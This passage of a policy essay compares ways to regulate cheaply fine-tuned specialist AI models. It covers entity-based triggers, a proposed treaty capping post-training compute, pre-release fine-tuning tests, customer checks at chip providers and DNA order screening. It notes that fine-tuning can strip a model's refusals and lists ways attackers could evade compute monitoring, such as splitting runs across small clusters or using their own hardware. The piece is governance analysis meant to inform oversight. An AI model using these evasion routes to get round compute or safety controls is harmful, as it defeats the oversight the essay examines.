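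An entity trigger would also avoid many arguments about how to count compute. A compute rule has to specify, for example, whether failed training runs count, how to treat a model that keeps learning after release, and whether a new model's total includes the compute of an older model that designed its architecture. Under an entity trigger, none of these questions affects whether the company is covered. Regulators could also examine risks outside any single model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

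An entity trigger therefore suits specialised models made by large companies. It would cover OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber however little extra training the model took. But a small team could do similar work on an open model without coming near the spending threshold. The attacker OpenAI imagined had a budget of $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion in the July FRONTIER Act's second tier. The rule could also treat identical models differently. A large company that trained a model for $7,800 would have duties that three students with the same model would not.

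Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want entity rules to be the only AI regulation, and they leave systems for tasks such as processing insurance claims to other laws. They could add that small teams usually build on a large developer's model, so the large developer can test what others might do with it. This works only if the regulator has power over that developer. Many of the cheap specialised models described earlier were built on Alibaba's Qwen models, and American regulators would have trouble enforcing such tests in China.

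Goemans and colleagues likewise warn that entity rules are hard to apply to open-weight models and decentralised development. Strict licensing could also protect established companies from competition, and internal safety procedures can become a formality. A related proposal would require all frontier developers to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, with appeals to a government supervisor and then the courts. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering such a body. Because its rules would bind frontier developers, they would also be hard to apply to small teams.

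### A treaty limit on post-training

Lower compute limits could reach some of these teams. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty led by the United States and China. The institute believes that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check the code and allow only approved methods.

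The separate limit for post-training exists because people have already downloaded many powerful models. Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using these models but can prevent large modifications. At $2 per chip-hour, with H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed, 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000 and 10^22 about $14,000. The treaty would treat the training runs described earlier very differently:

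| Training on an existing model | Added compute (FLOP) | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| PocketRL | about 1.1 × 10^19 | No approval needed |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 1.5 to 2.3 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | at most 1.4 × 10^22 | Approval needed only if the chips averaged over 72% of their rated speed |
| OpenAI's imagined attacker | about 1.8 × 10^23 | Banned |
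| Cursor's further pre-training of Kimi K2.5 | about 1.9 × 10^23 per trillion tokens | Banned after about half a trillion tokens |

Even this treaty would allow VibeThinker-1.5B's training, probably without inspection. But it could ban the training of a commercial coding assistant, unless the treaty's technical body granted an exemption. The treaty allows exemptions for activities considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

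Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by ability, but they say nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. To enforce their compute limits, they would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would take about six months to reach the post-training limit and five years to reach the general limit of 10^24 FLOP. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore break the post-training limit much more easily than the general one.

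The limits would also become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would drop below the 10^22 monitoring threshold in a little over four years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of up to a factor of 60 a year, which would reduce the time to about 13 months. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues worry most about sudden advances that make better use of fine-tuning or inference, because regulators might get little warning.

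Barnett, who also worked on the treaty proposal, describes other ways it could fail. Developers might learn to spread one training run across many small clusters, each below the monitoring limit, or get dangerous performance from a permitted model by running it for longer. If somebody published the weights of a dangerous model, governments would have to control the chips that run it. This would be much harder than controlling the chips used for training, because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

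In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that finding hidden chips would become impractical before the other parts of such a regime did. Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, over 600 times the treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster. Governments would depend more on sales records, informants and inspections to find smaller ones.

The treaty's main purpose is to prevent superintelligence. It looks hard to justify as a way to stop dangerous specialist models, since it places enormous burdens on ordinary developers and still permits many cheap fine-tunes. It might reduce the danger from specialists indirectly, because they would improve more slowly if nobody could train better base models. But that would come too late for dangerous skills that people can already add to published models.

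### Tests before release

Governments could require developers to test how dangerous a model can be made through fine-tuning before they publish its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This would identify a dangerous base model while its developer could still withhold it. The regulator would not have to find every later fine-tune, because the developer would already have tried to make the most dangerous ones.

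A $1 million test would add about 7% to the compute cost of training a model with 10^25 FLOP, at the same chip price and efficiency. But the compute to train VibeThinker-1.5B's base model cost about $240,000, so the test would cost about four times as much. A sensible rule would require less testing of small models, perhaps by letting their developers rely on results from stronger models. It would also need to apply below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, to cover models like gpt-oss.

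The main weakness is that a developer can test only the methods it knows about, while people can keep modifying published weights for years. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. An attacker with data the developer lacked could therefore make the model much more dangerous than the developer's test did. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how far fine-tuning will change a model, and doubt that one will appear soon.

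Developers can allow for this by assuming a stronger attacker than they expect and leaving a margin below the dangerous level. They can also repeat the test when methods improve to warn defenders of new dangers.

### Checks on customers

Companies that rent out chips or run training services could verify who their customers are, as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as feasible in the near term. It also describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at any data or code, and raise a warning as the customer approaches a legal threshold. Programs have also recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from patterns of power and network use, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

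Counting chip-hours would work better for frontier training than for cheap fine-tuning. Weibo used 3,900 chip-hours for VibeThinker-1.5B, about ten days on 16 chips. A warning threshold set that low would flag many ordinary customers. A developer could also avoid it by dividing the work among several providers, and PocketRL's training needed only one gaming card.

A managed service such as Thinking Machines' Tinker runs the training itself, so it is better placed to screen the examples and rewards that customers supply. It could refuse to train a model on methods for making pathogens more dangerous. But such screening could expose trade secrets or private data. Goemans and colleagues suggest having an automated system look for specific kinds of misuse, with people reading the records only after a strong warning. They consider combined checks more promising, such as looking for suspicious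 content that coincides with a sudden increase in computing. They admit that nobody has studied the legal and commercial obstacles in depth.

Determined attackers could still avoid customer checks by using their own hardware. The checks would mainly stop less skilled people who depend on a convenient service, and would give investigators a record of anyone else who used one.

### Controls at the point of harm

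Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but Ansari notes that controls outside the model can still work afterwards. Some controls do not involve AI companies. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence resembles a known pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This check works equally well whether the customer got help from a frontier model, a model fine-tuned for $10 or a textbook.

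According to Goemans and colleagues, the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use DNA suppliers with robust screening. A privately funded attacker could still look for a supplier that does not screen, so requiring every supplier to screen would be more useful. This would cost suppliers money and delay some legitimate orders, but it would not burden people who train models.

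Scher and colleagues doubt that defences of this kind can be enough. They expect some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, to remain much cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may get better tools first. These are good reasons not to rely on DNA screening alone, especially since a new sequence may not resemble anything on a list of known threats. Screening is still worth doing, because it can stop some attacks even when every rule about models has failed.

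Other dangers have no equivalent of the DNA supplier. An attacker can break into a computer over the internet without ordering anything, so the closest substitute is to find software flaws and get fixes to users faster. Political persuasion is even harder to restrict, because most of what a campaign chatbot does is legal. Telephone companies could require bulk senders of text messages to identify themselves, which would hinder a covert foreign campaign but not a domestic one willing to give its name.
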